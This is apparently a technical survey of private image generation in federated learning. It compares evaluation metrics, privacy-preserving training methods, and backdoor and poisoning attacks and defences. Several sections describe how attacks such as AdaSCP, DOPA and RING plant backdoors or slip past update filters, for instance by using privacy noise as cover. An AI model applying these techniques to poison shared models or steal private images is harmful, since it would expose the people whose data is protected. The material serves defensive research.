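Many people who generate private images want to train a classifier on them. To measure how well this works, the benchmark trains three classifiers on the generated images and reports the best accuracy on real test images. It adds noise when it uses real validation images to choose which version of each classifier to keep. Several earlier studies chose that version by its score on the test set, which can inflate accuracy and break the privacy guarantee.

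| Dataset | Trained on real images | FETA-Pro without noise | FETA-Pro, ε = 10 | FETA-Pro, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 91.0% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | Not reported | 47.0% | 37.9% |
| CelebA (gender) | 97.7% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| Camelyon (tumour in tissue) | 87.7% | 86.3% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

On CelebA, noise at ε = 10 almost tripled the FID but lowered gender classification accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Rough shapes are enough for the classifier, as with the private digits of Dockhorn and colleagues. CIFAR-10 classifiers must tell cats from dogs and cars from lorries, and they lose about half their accuracy. At the higher resolution of 128 × 128 pixels, CelebA accuracy also fell, to 73.4%, compared with about 61% for always choosing the more common gender.

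A generator with a better FID can produce worse images for training a classifier. In *DPImageBench*, a fine-tuned diffusion model had an FID of 95.4 on MNIST at ε = 10, and a classifier trained on its images reached 97.1% accuracy. A method that selects images from a pretrained model had a better (lower) FID of 45.3, but the classifier trained on its images reached only 32.7%.

FID can disagree with the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images because FID ignores labels. Suppose one feature separates cats from dogs and a second describes texture. If a generator gets the first feature right but shifts the texture of every image by 7, FID rises by 49, but a classifier can still learn to use the first feature to tell cats from dogs. If the generator instead produces perfect images but swaps their labels, FID is zero and a classifier trained on them is wrong about almost every real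 image.

Higher classifier accuracy does not always mean better images. In the experiments of Arroyo Galende and colleagues, noise raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on the GAN's digits from 40% to about 50%, probably by reducing mode collapse, even though FID got worse. For the DDPM, accuracy stayed stable up to σ = 0.2, although FID had doubled at that noise level. Accuracy on the VAE's images fell from about 60% to 15%, close to guessing. For the retinal scans, classifiers did little better than guessing with any of the three generators, even without noise.

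A project that needs only a classifier can train it privately on the real images instead of training a generator. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with training classifiers on synthetic images, using faces, skin conditions and chest X-rays. Classifiers trained on good synthetic images, particularly from diffusion models, could offer a better balance of accuracy and privacy than those trained on real images with DP-SGD. Some also did better for under-represented groups. However, they measured privacy by how well an attacker could tell which images were in the training set, and many of the generators had no formal privacy guarantee. The result therefore supports using synthetic images to defend against the attacks they tested, but it does not show that the same balance holds at a fixed ε.

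## What clipping and noise buy against poisoning, and how filtering compares

Clipping and noise can weaken or delay a poisoning attack, but they don't reliably stop a persistent or well-designed one. In tests on classifiers, clipping and noise worked well against a few attackers using older methods and much less well against newer attacks. The main alternative is filtering, in which the server discards suspicious updates or gives them less weight. In Gan and colleagues' tests on a federated diffusion model, the best filters preserved image quality and blocked every attack for 300 rounds, but the strongest attack got past one of these filters in a longer run.

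### How much one client can plant

With a server learning rate of 1, clipping lets one client move the global model by at most C/n per round, but these movements can add up. Suppose a backdoor requires moving the weights by 2 in a particular direction. With five clients and C = 1, a malicious client can move them by 0.2 per round, so the attack takes ten rounds instead of one.

Honest training may undo part of the planted change. If it removes a fraction r of the change each round, and the malicious client takes part in a fraction q of the rounds, the average planted change can't grow beyond

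qC / (nr)

With q = 1 and r = 0.1, the limit in this example is 2, so the attack only just fails. If the client takes part in one round in ten, the limit falls to 0.2. But if honest data have almost no effect on the backdoor, r is close to zero and clipping only delays the attack. This is a real danger when the trigger never appears in honest data.

Noise moves the weights randomly in every direction, including the attacker's. In that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of zC/n per round, while the attacker can contribute up to C/n. Over T rounds, the attacker's contributions can add up to TC/n, but the noise's standard deviation grows only to √T · zC/n, so the planted change can be up to √T/z times as large as the noise. At z = 1, noise can hide a change made in a single round, but after 100 rounds the planted change can be ten times as large as the noise. Noise in other directions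 may also damage the backdoor, just as it damages the image generator.

### Early tests with few attackers

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on a digit classifier trained on the handwriting of 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 chosen people as 1s. One of the 30 clients in every round (3.3%) was malicious and knew the clipping threshold. Clipping updates to a norm of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Clipping to a norm of 5 did not stop it, but adding weak noise then reduced the attack's success without hurting accuracy much.

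These conditions favoured the defence. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so clipping at 3 hardly affected them. Honest clients could also hold correctly labelled 7s from the same 30 people, and training on these worked against the backdoor. The attack became less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Sun and colleagues also warned that better attacks might exist within the same norm limit.

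Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with a word predictor. They used 1,000 clients per round and measured the backdoor after a single round of attack. The attack remained effective when at least 50 clients (5%) were malicious. Clipping thresholds low enough and noise levels high enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

The number of cooperating attackers helps explain why the results differ. At a threshold of 15, fifty malicious clients can together move the model by 50 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.75 in one round. Sun and colleagues' single attacker could move its model by only 0.1 at a threshold of 3. The models differ, so these distances are only roughly comparable.

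The same calculation helps explain why noise did not stop the word-prediction attack, which still reached 25% backdoor accuracy with noise of 0.1 added to the average update. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the fifty attackers could move the model 7.5 times as far in their chosen direction as the noise typically did.

Clipping was more effective than noise in this experiment, but a threshold that stops one backdoor can let another through. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to plant ten different sentences. Five of them needed updates longer than the threshold of 15, so the researchers left those five out of the noise test.

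Secure aggregation makes clipping harder to enforce. The server sees only the sum of the updates, so the clients must do the clipping, and a malicious client can skip it. Range proofs could prevent this by making each client prove cryptographically that its hidden update is within the norm bound. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient range proofs as an active area of research.

### What a privacy guarantee adds

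A client-level DP guarantee also limits poisoning. It bounds how much one client can change the probability of any training outcome, whether the client is honest or malicious. Applying the definition of DP once for each of k malicious clients gives

success with attackers ≤ e^(kε) · success without attackers + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Success here can be any measure between 0 and 1, such as the share of triggered images that a model misclassifies. Suppose this share would be 1% without an attack and δ is negligible. At ε = 1, the guarantee limits it to 2.7% with one malicious client, 7.4% with two and 20% with three. With five, the formula gives more than 100%, so there is no useful limit. At ε = 5, this happens with just one malicious client.

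The guarantee has several requirements:

- The server must enforce the clipping and ensure that the full amount of noise is present.
- The guarantee must cover whole clients. A malicious client can ignore a record-level method that it is supposed to run itself.
- The number of malicious clients must be small, because the limit grows exponentially with k.
- The stated ε must cover all the rounds in which a malicious client could take part.

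Weak DP fails these requirements because its ε is too large. Xie and colleagues (2023) developed certified guarantees of this kind for federated learning. Actual attacks may do much less damage than the worst case, so a defence with a useless guarantee may still be useful in practice.

The guarantee limits deliberate leaks of private images as well as accidental ones, and it is more useful against such theft than against misclassification. Without the malicious client, the model would learn nothing about images that only this client holds, and a trigger could reproduce one only by extreme luck. If the chance of this is one in a billion, one malicious client could raise it to at most about one in 45,000, plus δ, at ε = 10.

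With only five clients, the noise needed for this protection at an ε of about 8 would overwhelm a diffusion model's updates. A federation would need thousands of clients to produce good images under such a guarantee.

### Newer attacks on classifiers

Qin and colleagues tested clipping and weak noise against their own attack, DOPA, and two earlier ones, Neurotoxin and A3FL. They started with a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and 100 clients with mildly uneven data, ten of which took part in each round. The attacks lasted 50 rounds. These are the shares of triggered images that the model then assigned to the attacker's class:

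| Defence | Neurotoxin, 10 malicious clients | A3FL, 1 malicious client | A3FL, 5 malicious clients | DOPA, 1 malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping at 1.0 | 3.4% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Clipping at 1.0 and noise of 0.0015 | 1.7% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

Clipping at 1.0 almost eliminated the oldest attack but did nothing against the newer ones. Adding weak noise to clipping gave almost no further protection.

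DOPA succeeded at C = 0.1 even though the malicious client could hardly change the model. The server probably selected this client about five times in 50 rounds. If the server weights clients equally, each selection could move the model by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in total. The attack needs only small changes because it optimises the trigger as well as the weights, and finds patterns that the classifier already tends to misread.

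Some of DOPA's success isn't due to poisoning, because its trigger also fooled a separate, unpoisoned model 50.4% of the time. No limit on client updates could have prevented that. But on the harder TinyImageNet dataset, where the trigger seemed to have little effect without poisoning, the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time under clipping. All these experiments used one random seed, and Qin and colleagues don't report how much clipping reduced accuracy.

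Clipping might work better against theft of images from a diffusion model. The attacker has to store a private image in the weights of a model that has never learned it. This probably requires a larger change than making a classifier choose the wrong label, because a trigger can exploit a weakness the classifier already has. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, the theft did not succeed within 300 rounds under plain averaging unless the malicious client enlarged its update. That result is a reason to test clipping, but it doesn't show that clipping would work.

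### When privacy noise hides the attacker

Privacy noise can help an attacker if clients add it before the server looks for suspicious updates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, studied federations in which each client runs DP-SGD to protect individual records. In their main tests, 30 of 120 clients took part in each round, and 20% of them were malicious.

They compared three kinds of malicious client. Some skipped the privacy noise, some added it as honest clients do, and some coordinated with one another so that each update looked noisy but the backdoor survived averaging. The last of these is their own attack, RING. The table gives attack success on MNIST at ε = 5, without a filter and with two filters that look for unusual updates:

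| Malicious clients | No filter | DeepSight | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the noise | 99.95% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Add noise as honest clients do | 96.6% | 95.6% | 69.3% |
| Coordinate their updates (RING) | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Privacy noise barely weakened the backdoor but made it much harder to detect. When malicious clients skipped the noise, the DeepSight filter kept only 4% of their updates and all of the honest clients' updates. When they added it, DeepSight kept every update from both groups.

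The noise hides the differences in direction that many filters use to compare updates. Suppose two clients have identical updates, and each adds independent noise r times as long as its update. The cosine similarity of the noisy updates is about 1/(1 + r²), so at r = 20 it falls from 1 to 0.0025. Identical updates then look almost unrelated, and so do honest and malicious ones. In a large diffusion model, the noise could be even longer relative to the update.

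Across four image and text datasets and six filters, RING's average success rate was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for attacks that added ordinary noise and 51.9% for attacks that added none. Li and colleagues used an ε of 5 for MNIST and the text dataset, and 20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where stronger privacy reduced accuracy too much.

RING did fail in some settings. On MNIST at ε = 10, three of the six filters limited its success rate to between 11% and 14%, because there was less noise to conceal the attack. When two of the 30 clients were malicious instead of six, a filter called MESAS limited it to 4%. These exceptions matter for small federations, where an attacker may control only one client and have nobody to coordinate with.

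Li and colleagues also tried adding more noise at the server. The strongest noise lowered RING's success on MNIST from 99.9% to 42.5%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, which is close to guessing. Honest clients had already added noise to their updates, so the test is a poor guide to the effect of server noise alone.

A server that filters noise-free updates and adds noise afterwards avoids this problem, because the attacker has no client noise to imitate. However, clients must trust the server with their individual updates. If a federation of hospitals uses DP-SGD at each site, the operator should test its filter on updates that already contain the planned noise.

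Nearly all this evidence comes from models that assign labels or predict words. An image generator may fail at a lower noise level than a classifier, and a backdoor that stores images may respond differently from one that changes a label, so the success rates are not estimates for generators.

### Filtering updates in a diffusion model

Gan and colleagues tested five filters on diffusion models, but excluded clipping and noise because of the training failure they reported. The filters work as follows:

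- Krum adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total.
- Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the smallest totals.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates point in very similar directions, because it assumes that they are working together.
- RFA replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
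- Multi-metrics combines several measures of distance and direction and keeps the updates that look most typical.

One of the five clients (20%) was malicious. Each attack started from the finished CIFAR-10 model, which had an FID of 6.24, and lasted 300 rounds on non-IID data. The table covers two attacks, model replacement and AdaSCP. Gan and colleagues designed AdaSCP, which adjusts its updates to get past filters. An error above 0.1 between the private images and their triggered copies again means the theft has largely failed.

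| Server's method | FID, model replacement | Error, model replacement | FID, AdaSCP | Error, AdaSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 12.86 | 0.007 | 12.93 | 0.012 |
| Krum | 8.29 | 0.145 | 30.68 | 0.086 |
| Multi-Krum | 6.23 | 0.143 | 8.23 | 0.127 |
| FoolsGold | 459.64 | 0.312 | 24.21 | 0.013 |
| RFA | 6.12 | 0.119 | 8.22 | 0.123 |
| Multi-metrics | 70.98 | 0.169 | 15.04 | 0.033 |

Multi-Krum and RFA gave the best results. Across all five attacks, FID stayed between 6.0 and 8.2 with Multi-Krum and between 5.6 and 8.2 with RFA, and the error never fell below 0.1 with either. AdaSCP's results against Multi-Krum were stable over three random seeds, with an average FID of 8.07 and an average error of 0.128.

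Krum did worse because it uses one client's update and discards the other four. If it selects the malicious client, no honest updates dilute the attack. Even when it selects an honest client, the model moves towards that client's data alone. Under the five attacks, Krum's FID ranged from 8.3 to 132.0.

FoolsGold is badly suited to stopping a single attacker. Honest clients learning the same task may send similar updates, while the malicious client's update looks different. The filter can then reduce the honest clients' weight and leave the attacker with most of the influence. This is probably why the model was unusable after model replacement, because the attacker's enlarged update moves the model much too far if it receives most of the weight.

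The two best filters were less reliable on other datasets. On CelebA faces, model replacement reduced the error under RFA to 0.086, with an FID of only 5.49. Multi-Krum kept the error above 0.1 for every attack on all three datasets, but on 256 × 256 bedroom photographs its FID ranged from 12.3 to 39.9, compared with 9.84 for the starting model. Filtering may not have caused that loss of quality, because plain averaging also gave FIDs between 10.8 and 33.2 under the same attacks.

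AdaSCP defeated Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 when Gan and colleagues extended the attack from 300 to 1,500 rounds. The error fell to 0.009 and the FID was 8.55, so the model could reproduce the private images while its ordinary samples remained good. A filter that works in a short test may therefore fail during a full training run, and FID does not clearly reveal the failure.

The filters had the best chance of catching AdaSCP at the start, when its updates were about 6.7 times as far from the global model as honest ones. The updates moved closer as the attack adapted. Clipping at the honest length would have shortened the first updates by about 85%, but the later ones by much less. Combining clipping with a filter could limit the damage when a malicious update gets through. However, DOPA succeeded 99.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 against Flame, which combines a filter, clipping and noise.

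Adding honest clients gave little protection. Under plain averaging, increasing the number of clients from five to ten reduced the attacker's share to 10%, but AdaSCP's error rose only from 0.012 to 0.018.

These scores aren't enough to conclude that filtering lowers quality less than clipping does. The filtered runs started from an already trained model, while the clipped model with an FID of 80.82 trained from scratch. There are also no FIDs for filtered runs without an attacker, which would show how much filtering alone lowers quality. The closest substitute is the Multi-Krum run under model replacement, where FID and error barely differed from those of the starting model, so Multi-Krum probably excluded the attacker without doing much harm to the model.

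### Removing a backdoor with clean training

Gan and colleagues also tested whether honest training could remove a backdoor. They continued training the CIFAR-10 model that AdaSCP had poisoned under plain averaging, this time with clean data and honest clients. After about 100 rounds, the error rose above 0.1, so the theft had largely stopped working. FID also improved as training continued.

This precaution takes far fewer rounds than the 2,000 of the original training, but it works only if the malicious client is no longer taking part. An operator who doesn't know which client is malicious could use a small group of trusted clients or suitable public data for the last 100 rounds. That might shift the model towards the trusted group's images, so the operator should check recall as well as FID.

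A hundred rounds may not be enough in other settings. Gan and colleagues tested only one poisoned model, and a few private images could still be recoverable even when the average error is above 0.1. Some classifier backdoors last much longer. DOPA's success rate stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under several defences, although its trigger can partly work without a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, while those planted near convergence tended to last.

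Another defence is to release generated images but not the model. The triggers in Gan and colleagues' attack are patterns in the random noise from which generation starts. If users can't choose this noise, they can't insert a trigger. The model still contains the backdoor, though, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it.

### Detecting a malicious client in a federated GAN

Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, studied an attack meant to ruin the generator's images. Four clients each held 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. One malicious client added a coloured patch, covering 0.39% of the image, to all its training pictures. Clients shared their generators but kept their discriminators local.

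The malicious client's discriminator quickly learned to recognise real images by the patch. The client's generator then received little useful feedback and had a high loss, and averaging spread the damage to the other clients.

Jin and Li tested two defences. In one, the server only collects each client's generator loss for the first ten rounds. It then looks for outliers with an isolation forest, which flags values that are easy to separate from the rest. Each time the server flags a client, it reduces that client's weight, and the reductions get larger. Under the published algorithm, ten flags cut the weight to 0.3% of its starting value, before the server rescales all the weights to add up to one.

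The other defence changes local training to use a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. The penalty reduces how sharply the discriminator's output changes in response to small changes in an image, which makes it harder for the patch to dominate training.

| Training | FID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 121.76 |
| Ordinary training, attacked | 393.86 |
| Detection, attacked | 131.72 |
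| Regularised local training, attacked | 110.40 |
| Both defences, attacked | 102.53 |

Detection alone recovered almost all the lost quality. Regularised training alone left the patch visible in some generated images, but the patch disappeared when Jin and Li combined the defences.

The combined defence scored better under attack than ordinary training did without one, probably because the new loss made training more stable. Jin and Li also changed the optimiser and normalisation layers. They don't report a regularised run without an attacker, so the scores don't show how much the attack still harmed regularised training.

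Detection also depends on clients reporting their loss honestly. The malicious client in this experiment follows the training procedure and reports its true loss, and Jin and Li suggest using trusted hardware to enforce this. A client that controls its own software could report a normal loss instead. A hidden backdoor might also leave the loss almost unchanged, since it is designed to preserve the quality of ordinary images.

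*Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2023) extended the detection method to GANs that generate labelled images. Jin and Li tested it on two medical datasets with patches covering between 0.5% and 6.25% of each image. Images from the attacked generators were of little use for training diagnostic classifiers. After the server suppressed the malicious clients, adding generated images to the training data improved the classifiers.

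### How to compare the defences fairly

A fair test would plot attack success against FID for clipping, noise and filtering, using the same model, data and attackers. For image theft, success could be the share of private images that a trigger reproduces with an error below a fixed limit. Each defence setting would give one point, and the best settings would have low FID and low attack success.

The test should vary C from well below the typical length of an honest update to well above it, and z from zero to the level needed for a useful privacy guarantee. It should cover clipping alone, noise alone and the two together. For Multi-Krum, it should vary the number of updates that the server averages. Every setting also needs a run without an attacker, to separate the rise in FID caused by the defence from the rise caused by the attack.

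AdaSCP relies on a signal in the global model that clipping or noise can disrupt, so testing against it alone might overstate how well these defences work. The test should also include model replacement, which doesn't need this signal, and attacks designed to stay within the clipping threshold. It should vary the number of malicious clients and use several random seeds.

Finally, the runs need to be long, since Multi-Krum blocked AdaSCP for 300 rounds but not for 1,500. An operator could begin by testing several values of C, each for 1,500 rounds and starting from the same trained model.

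## Changing the training so that clipping and noise do less damage

If no combination of the clipping threshold C and noise multiplier z gives acceptable images, the operator can change what the clients train or what they send. The noise in one round is at least z√d/n times as long as the average clipped update, where d is the number of weights and n the number of clients. Adaptive thresholds barely change this ratio while most updates are longer than C. Sharing only the decoder of an autoencoder roughly halves d, which shortens the noise by about 30%. For a larger improvement, the operator can train a small part of a pretrained model, use far more data, protect less of each image, or add the noise to the images instead of the updates.

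### Training a small part of a public model

Only the weights that clients train need noise. If clients start from a public model and train 1% of its weights, the number of trained weights, d, falls by a factor of 100 and the noise norm falls by a factor of 10. For the diffusion model with 35.7 million parameters at z = 1, the ratio of noise norm to clipping norm falls from 1,195 to about 120 with five clients, and from 6 to 0.6 with 1,000.

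The length of the noise vector depends on the number of trained weights, not on their share of the model. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of public text-to-image models, has about a billion parameters, so training 1% of them means training about 10 million. The noise vector is then still about half as long as in full training of the much smaller CIFAR-10 model.

Good initial weights also make clipping less harmful. They need to change less during training, so the limit of C per round slows progress less. Training also takes fewer rounds, which allows a lower noise multiplier z at the same ε.

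The usual technique is LoRA, which trains only two thin matrices, A and B, for each frozen weight matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, A can be 1,000 × 5 and B 5 × 1,000, so clients train 10,000 numbers instead of a million.

If a server averages A and B separately, their product is not the average of the clients' changes. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and two clients return (A, B) = (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each client's change is 1 × 3 = 3, but A and B both average to 2, which gives a change of 4. If all clients keep A at the same random starting values and train only B, the average is exact and the number of trained weights falls by about another half, but the model has less freedom to adapt.

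*Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains diffusion models on ImageNet, then fine-tunes them using LoRA with DP-SGD. Fine-tuning 3.6% of the weights on 64 × 64 CelebA faces gave an FID of 8.4 at ε = 10 and 12.0 at ε = 1. On 256 × 256 faces, the scores were 17.2 and 20.0. FETA-Pro, which uses no public images, scored 72.7 at 64 × 64 and ε = 10. The protocols differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap.

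Training even fewer weights can make sample quality worse. Tsai and colleagues adapted the attention layers, which relate different parts of an image to one another. When they adapted only the output projections of these layers, they trained a third as many weights, which should reduce the norm of the noise by about 40%, but FID worsened from 8.4 to 12.9.

### Choosing which weights to train

*DP-SAPF* uses the private data to choose which weights to train. It computes each private image's gradient for the attention matrices, clips it, averages over all images and adds noise. It then ranks the matrices by the length of their noisy gradients and trains the top share using LoRA with DP-SGD. A matrix with a large gradient has more signal relative to the same noise, so the selection improves the signal as well as reducing d. On CelebA, the selection used 0.17% of the privacy budget at ε = 10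 and 13% at ε = 1.

These are the FIDs with Stable Diffusion 1.5. PE, a competing method, generates many images with the public model, then repeatedly selects those closest to the private images and makes variations of them. It does not change the model's weights.

| Private images | Untouched public model | PE, ε = 10 | DP-SAPF, ε = 1 | DP-SAPF, ε = 10 | DP-SAPF, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
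| CIFAR-10 | 38.2 | 10.9 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| CelebA, 256 × 256 | 110.0 | 40.4 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 19.2 |
| Retinal scans | 239.3 | 104.2 | 85.4 | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Tissue samples | 406.5 | 55.9 | 139.0 | 145.0 | 118.0 |

(A second table in the paper lists 24.6 instead of 26.6 for CIFAR-10.)

On the first three datasets, noise at ε = 10 raised FID by only 4 to 6 points. Clipping or the restriction to a few matrices may have done more harm, since ordinary LoRA without privacy reached an FID of 12.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4 for DP-SAPF without noise. The paper doesn't separate the effect of clipping from that of the restriction.

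PE had the best FID on CIFAR-10 and the tissue samples, but its images were less useful for training classifiers. On CelebA, a gender classifier reached 64.1% accuracy when trained on PE's images and 90.2% when trained on DP-SAPF's. Images from the untouched public model gave 89.6%, so private training added only 0.6 percentage points. An operator who only needs a classifier should test the untouched model first.

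*DP-SAPF* also reports very poor samples from Stable Diffusion when LoRA is applied to all the attention matrices, as Tsai and colleagues do. FID on CIFAR-10 was 384.3 at ε = 10, ten times worse than without any training. The paper attributes this to noise in sensitive middle layers, and leaving those layers out reduced FID to 31.3. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because FID was slightly better at ε = 1, where the noise is stronger. Tsai and colleagues' good results also show that the method can work. An unsuitable learning rate is another possible cause.

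Choosing the matrices by hand worked about as well as DP-SAPF on CIFAR-10, where training only the query matrices in the layers that connect the text prompt to the image gave an FID of 25.4. On CelebA, the same choice did worse, with an FID of 34.0 compared with DP-SAPF's 23.6. Random selection failed, with an FID of 146.3 on CIFAR-10. Choosing by hand is safe for privacy only if the operator experiments on public images.

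All these experiments used pooled data and protected single images. Fine-tuning with DP-SAPF also took 26 GB of graphics memory, which a hospital can provide but a phone can't. *SPIRE* (Ozkara, Zhou and Diggavi, 2026) comes closer to a federated test. It trains a diffusion model across clients, then adapts it to new clients by updating only hundreds of parameters. If a server had to add noise to 400 such parameters from five clients at z = 1, the noise vector would be four times as long as the largest possible signal. SPIRE is designed for personalisation, so its results don't show how such a small update survives noise. A test could start from the code in *Federated Diffusion Model Training with Flower (Quickstart Example)* (aashmohd), which fine-tunes a small version of Stable Diffusion across clients with LoRA and adds differential privacy.

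### When public and private images differ

Public pre-training helps less if the private images look nothing like the public ones. The retinal scans generated with DP-SAPF had an FID of 71.8 even without added noise, so relaxing the privacy guarantee would not have made them good.

It is also hard to predict which public model will adapt best. One of the four models in the *DP-SAPF* experiments specialised in medical images. It had the best FID on retinal scans before fine-tuning (128.1, compared with 239.3 or more for the others) but the worst after private fine-tuning at ε = 10 (99.1, compared with about 80). An operator should therefore compare candidates after a short fine-tuning run on public images of the same kind as the private ones.

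A small private dataset can cancel the benefit too. Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 1,020 private flower photographs, using LoRA on less than 2% of the weights. FID was still about 35 at ε = 1,000, compared with 11 to 13 without privacy. Since ε = 1,000 requires little noise, clipping or settings chosen for stronger noise may account for much of the gap.

Another objection is that the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning, so it does not protect a person whose photograph was already in the public training set. Overlap between the public and private data would also inflate the benchmark scores. *DP-SAPF* acknowledges that this may have happened and compares methods only when they start from the same public model. This makes the comparison fairer, but all the scores may still be too high.

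### Using larger batches and more data

More data reduces the noise left after averaging and lowers the noise multiplier z needed for the same ε. This means finding more clients when the protection is client-level, but each client can use larger batches when it is record-level.

Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, trained a diffusion model with 32.8 million parameters on two datasets of very different sizes. They used 3 million photographs of bedrooms, and a much smaller set of animal faces called AFHQ. From their settings, one can calculate how long the noise was compared with the largest possible average of the clipped gradients:

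| Dataset | ε | Batch size | z | Noise as a multiple of the largest possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 8 | 128 | 0.86 | 38 |
| Bedrooms | 0.5 | 16,384 | 15.6 | 5.5 |

The bedroom run had a far better ratio despite its much stricter ε. It also made 500 passes through the data, compared with five in the ordinary run, so it processed 100 times as many images.

Even so, ordinary DP-SGD on the bedrooms produced images with severe colour distortion. More data was not enough to fix a model trained from random weights at ε = 0.5.

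It should work better combined with partial fine-tuning, because the two reductions in noise relative to signal multiply. With five hospitals, batches of 4,096 images and z = 1, training 1% of the 35.7 million weights would cut the noise from 0.65 to 0.065 times the largest possible signal. Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination for a federated diffusion model.

### Protecting only part of each image

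Some projects need to hide only certain details, such as number plates in photographs of cars. Mahloujifar and colleagues define a weaker guarantee for this, called feature differential privacy. The operator declares which features of each image are public. The replacement form of the guarantee applies to any two datasets that differ only in the private features of one image. If everything except the number plate is public, changing the plate in one image must leave the distribution of trained models nearly the same.

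In their image experiments, the public feature was a blurred copy of each picture. They tried two methods:

- The model first trains on the blurred copies without clipping or noise, and then on the full images with DP-SGD.
- After the same start, training splits the gradient in two. One part depends only on the blurred copy and needs neither clipping nor noise. The other is the difference between the full gradient and the blurred one, which training clips and adds noise to.

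The second method draws a separate batch for each part. If both parts used the same batch, the exact public gradient could reveal which images were in it, and the private part would lose the benefit of random sampling.

These are the FIDs:

| Training | Animal faces, ε = 8 | Bedrooms, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 25.2 | 26.5 |
| Blurred images only | 149.1 | 264.2 |
| Ordinary DP-SGD | 286.7 | Severe colour distortion |
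| Blurred start, then DP-SGD | 115.5 | 42.4 |
| Blurred start, then split gradient | 101.9 | 43.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the blurred start. Splitting the gradient helped only on the animal faces, and those runs also discarded blurry samples before scoring. The blurred start doesn't change the noise-to-signal ratio in DP-SGD, but the model has already learned rough shapes and colours by the time the noise begins.

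Each score is based on only 2,000 generated images. With so few, sampling error can add many points, so the true score of the bedroom model without privacy may be better than 26.5. The comparison between the scores is more informative than their absolute values.

The ε of 0.5 is a much weaker guarantee than it would be under ordinary differential privacy. The model may reveal the blurred copies entirely, including whose picture was in the dataset. The guarantee limits only how much more an attacker who already knows the blurred picture can learn about the original. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that someone may recognise the owner of an unusual car without seeing its plate, and advise against copying the public features from their experiments. If software finds the private regions automatically, any plate it misses is treated as public.

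The paper mentions federated learning only as future work. The method would suit medical scans in which a small region identifies the patient, but not scans in which the overall shape does.

### Adding noise to the images instead of the updates

Patel and colleagues avoid private weight updates altogether. They cite an earlier team that found DP-SGD made CIFAR-10 diffusion training diverge even at ε of about 50, and that clipping or noise alone also made it fail. Gan and colleagues had a similar experience, but the failure isn't universal, since Dockhorn and colleagues trained small diffusion models with both clipping and noise.

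Their method, PFDM, needs a single round of communication:

1. Each client treats an image as a vector of pixel values and clips it to length C. This lowers the contrast of images that exceed the limit.
2. The client adds the noise of the first t_0 diffusion steps and uploads the noisy image.
3. The server pools all the noisy images and trains a shared diffusion model on them.
4. Each client trains its own denoiser on its clean images and keeps it private.

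To make a picture, the shared model turns random noise into a noisy image that has the rough layout, and the client's private denoiser then removes the remaining noise and adds the detail.

Clipping changes what the shared model learns because its training images never have full contrast. Clients therefore train their own denoisers on both clipped and unclipped images, label each image as one or the other, and use the unclipped label when they generate.

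Two clipped images are at most 2C apart, so ρ is 2C²/σ². Here σ = √((1 − a_t0)/a_t0) is the standard deviation of the noise on the scale of the original pixels, and a_t0 is the share of the squared signal left after t_0 steps. The privacy calculation then converts ρ to ε in the same way as for client updates.

With C = 10 and t_0 = 690 out of 1,000 steps, ε is about 10 at δ = 0.00001. This protects every image even from the server.

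At that ε, σ is about 1.1C, so the norm of the noise added to an image with p pixel values is about 1.1√p times the maximum norm of the clipped image. For CIFAR-10, where p is 3,072, it is about 63 times. The noise no longer depends on the number of weights, and the server can train for any number of rounds without using more of the privacy budget, but it has to learn from whatever the noisy images have in common.

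Patel and colleagues report these FIDs at ε = 10, averaged over the classes that are common and rare in one client's data:

| Dataset | Pooled data, no privacy | Client trains alone | PFDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.95 | 28.16 | 27.82 |
| Coloured MNIST | 1.66 | 4.09 | 3.26 |
| CelebA | 12.71 | 32.40 | 23.10 |

Training together helped clients a lot on faces, which share a rough layout, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, where layout varies between classes. A client training on CIFAR-10 would do about as well alone, without uploading anything.

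On MNIST, PFDM scored 6.96, while a federated version of Dockhorn and colleagues' method scored 33.73. The scores aren't directly comparable because PFDM's final images come partly from a denoiser trained on clean private images without any noise. The privacy guarantee covers the uploads and the shared model but not the final images, so a hospital that publishes them could reveal its patients' scans. PFDM therefore suits clients that want a better generator for internal use, but it doesn't give the federation a single private generator to release.

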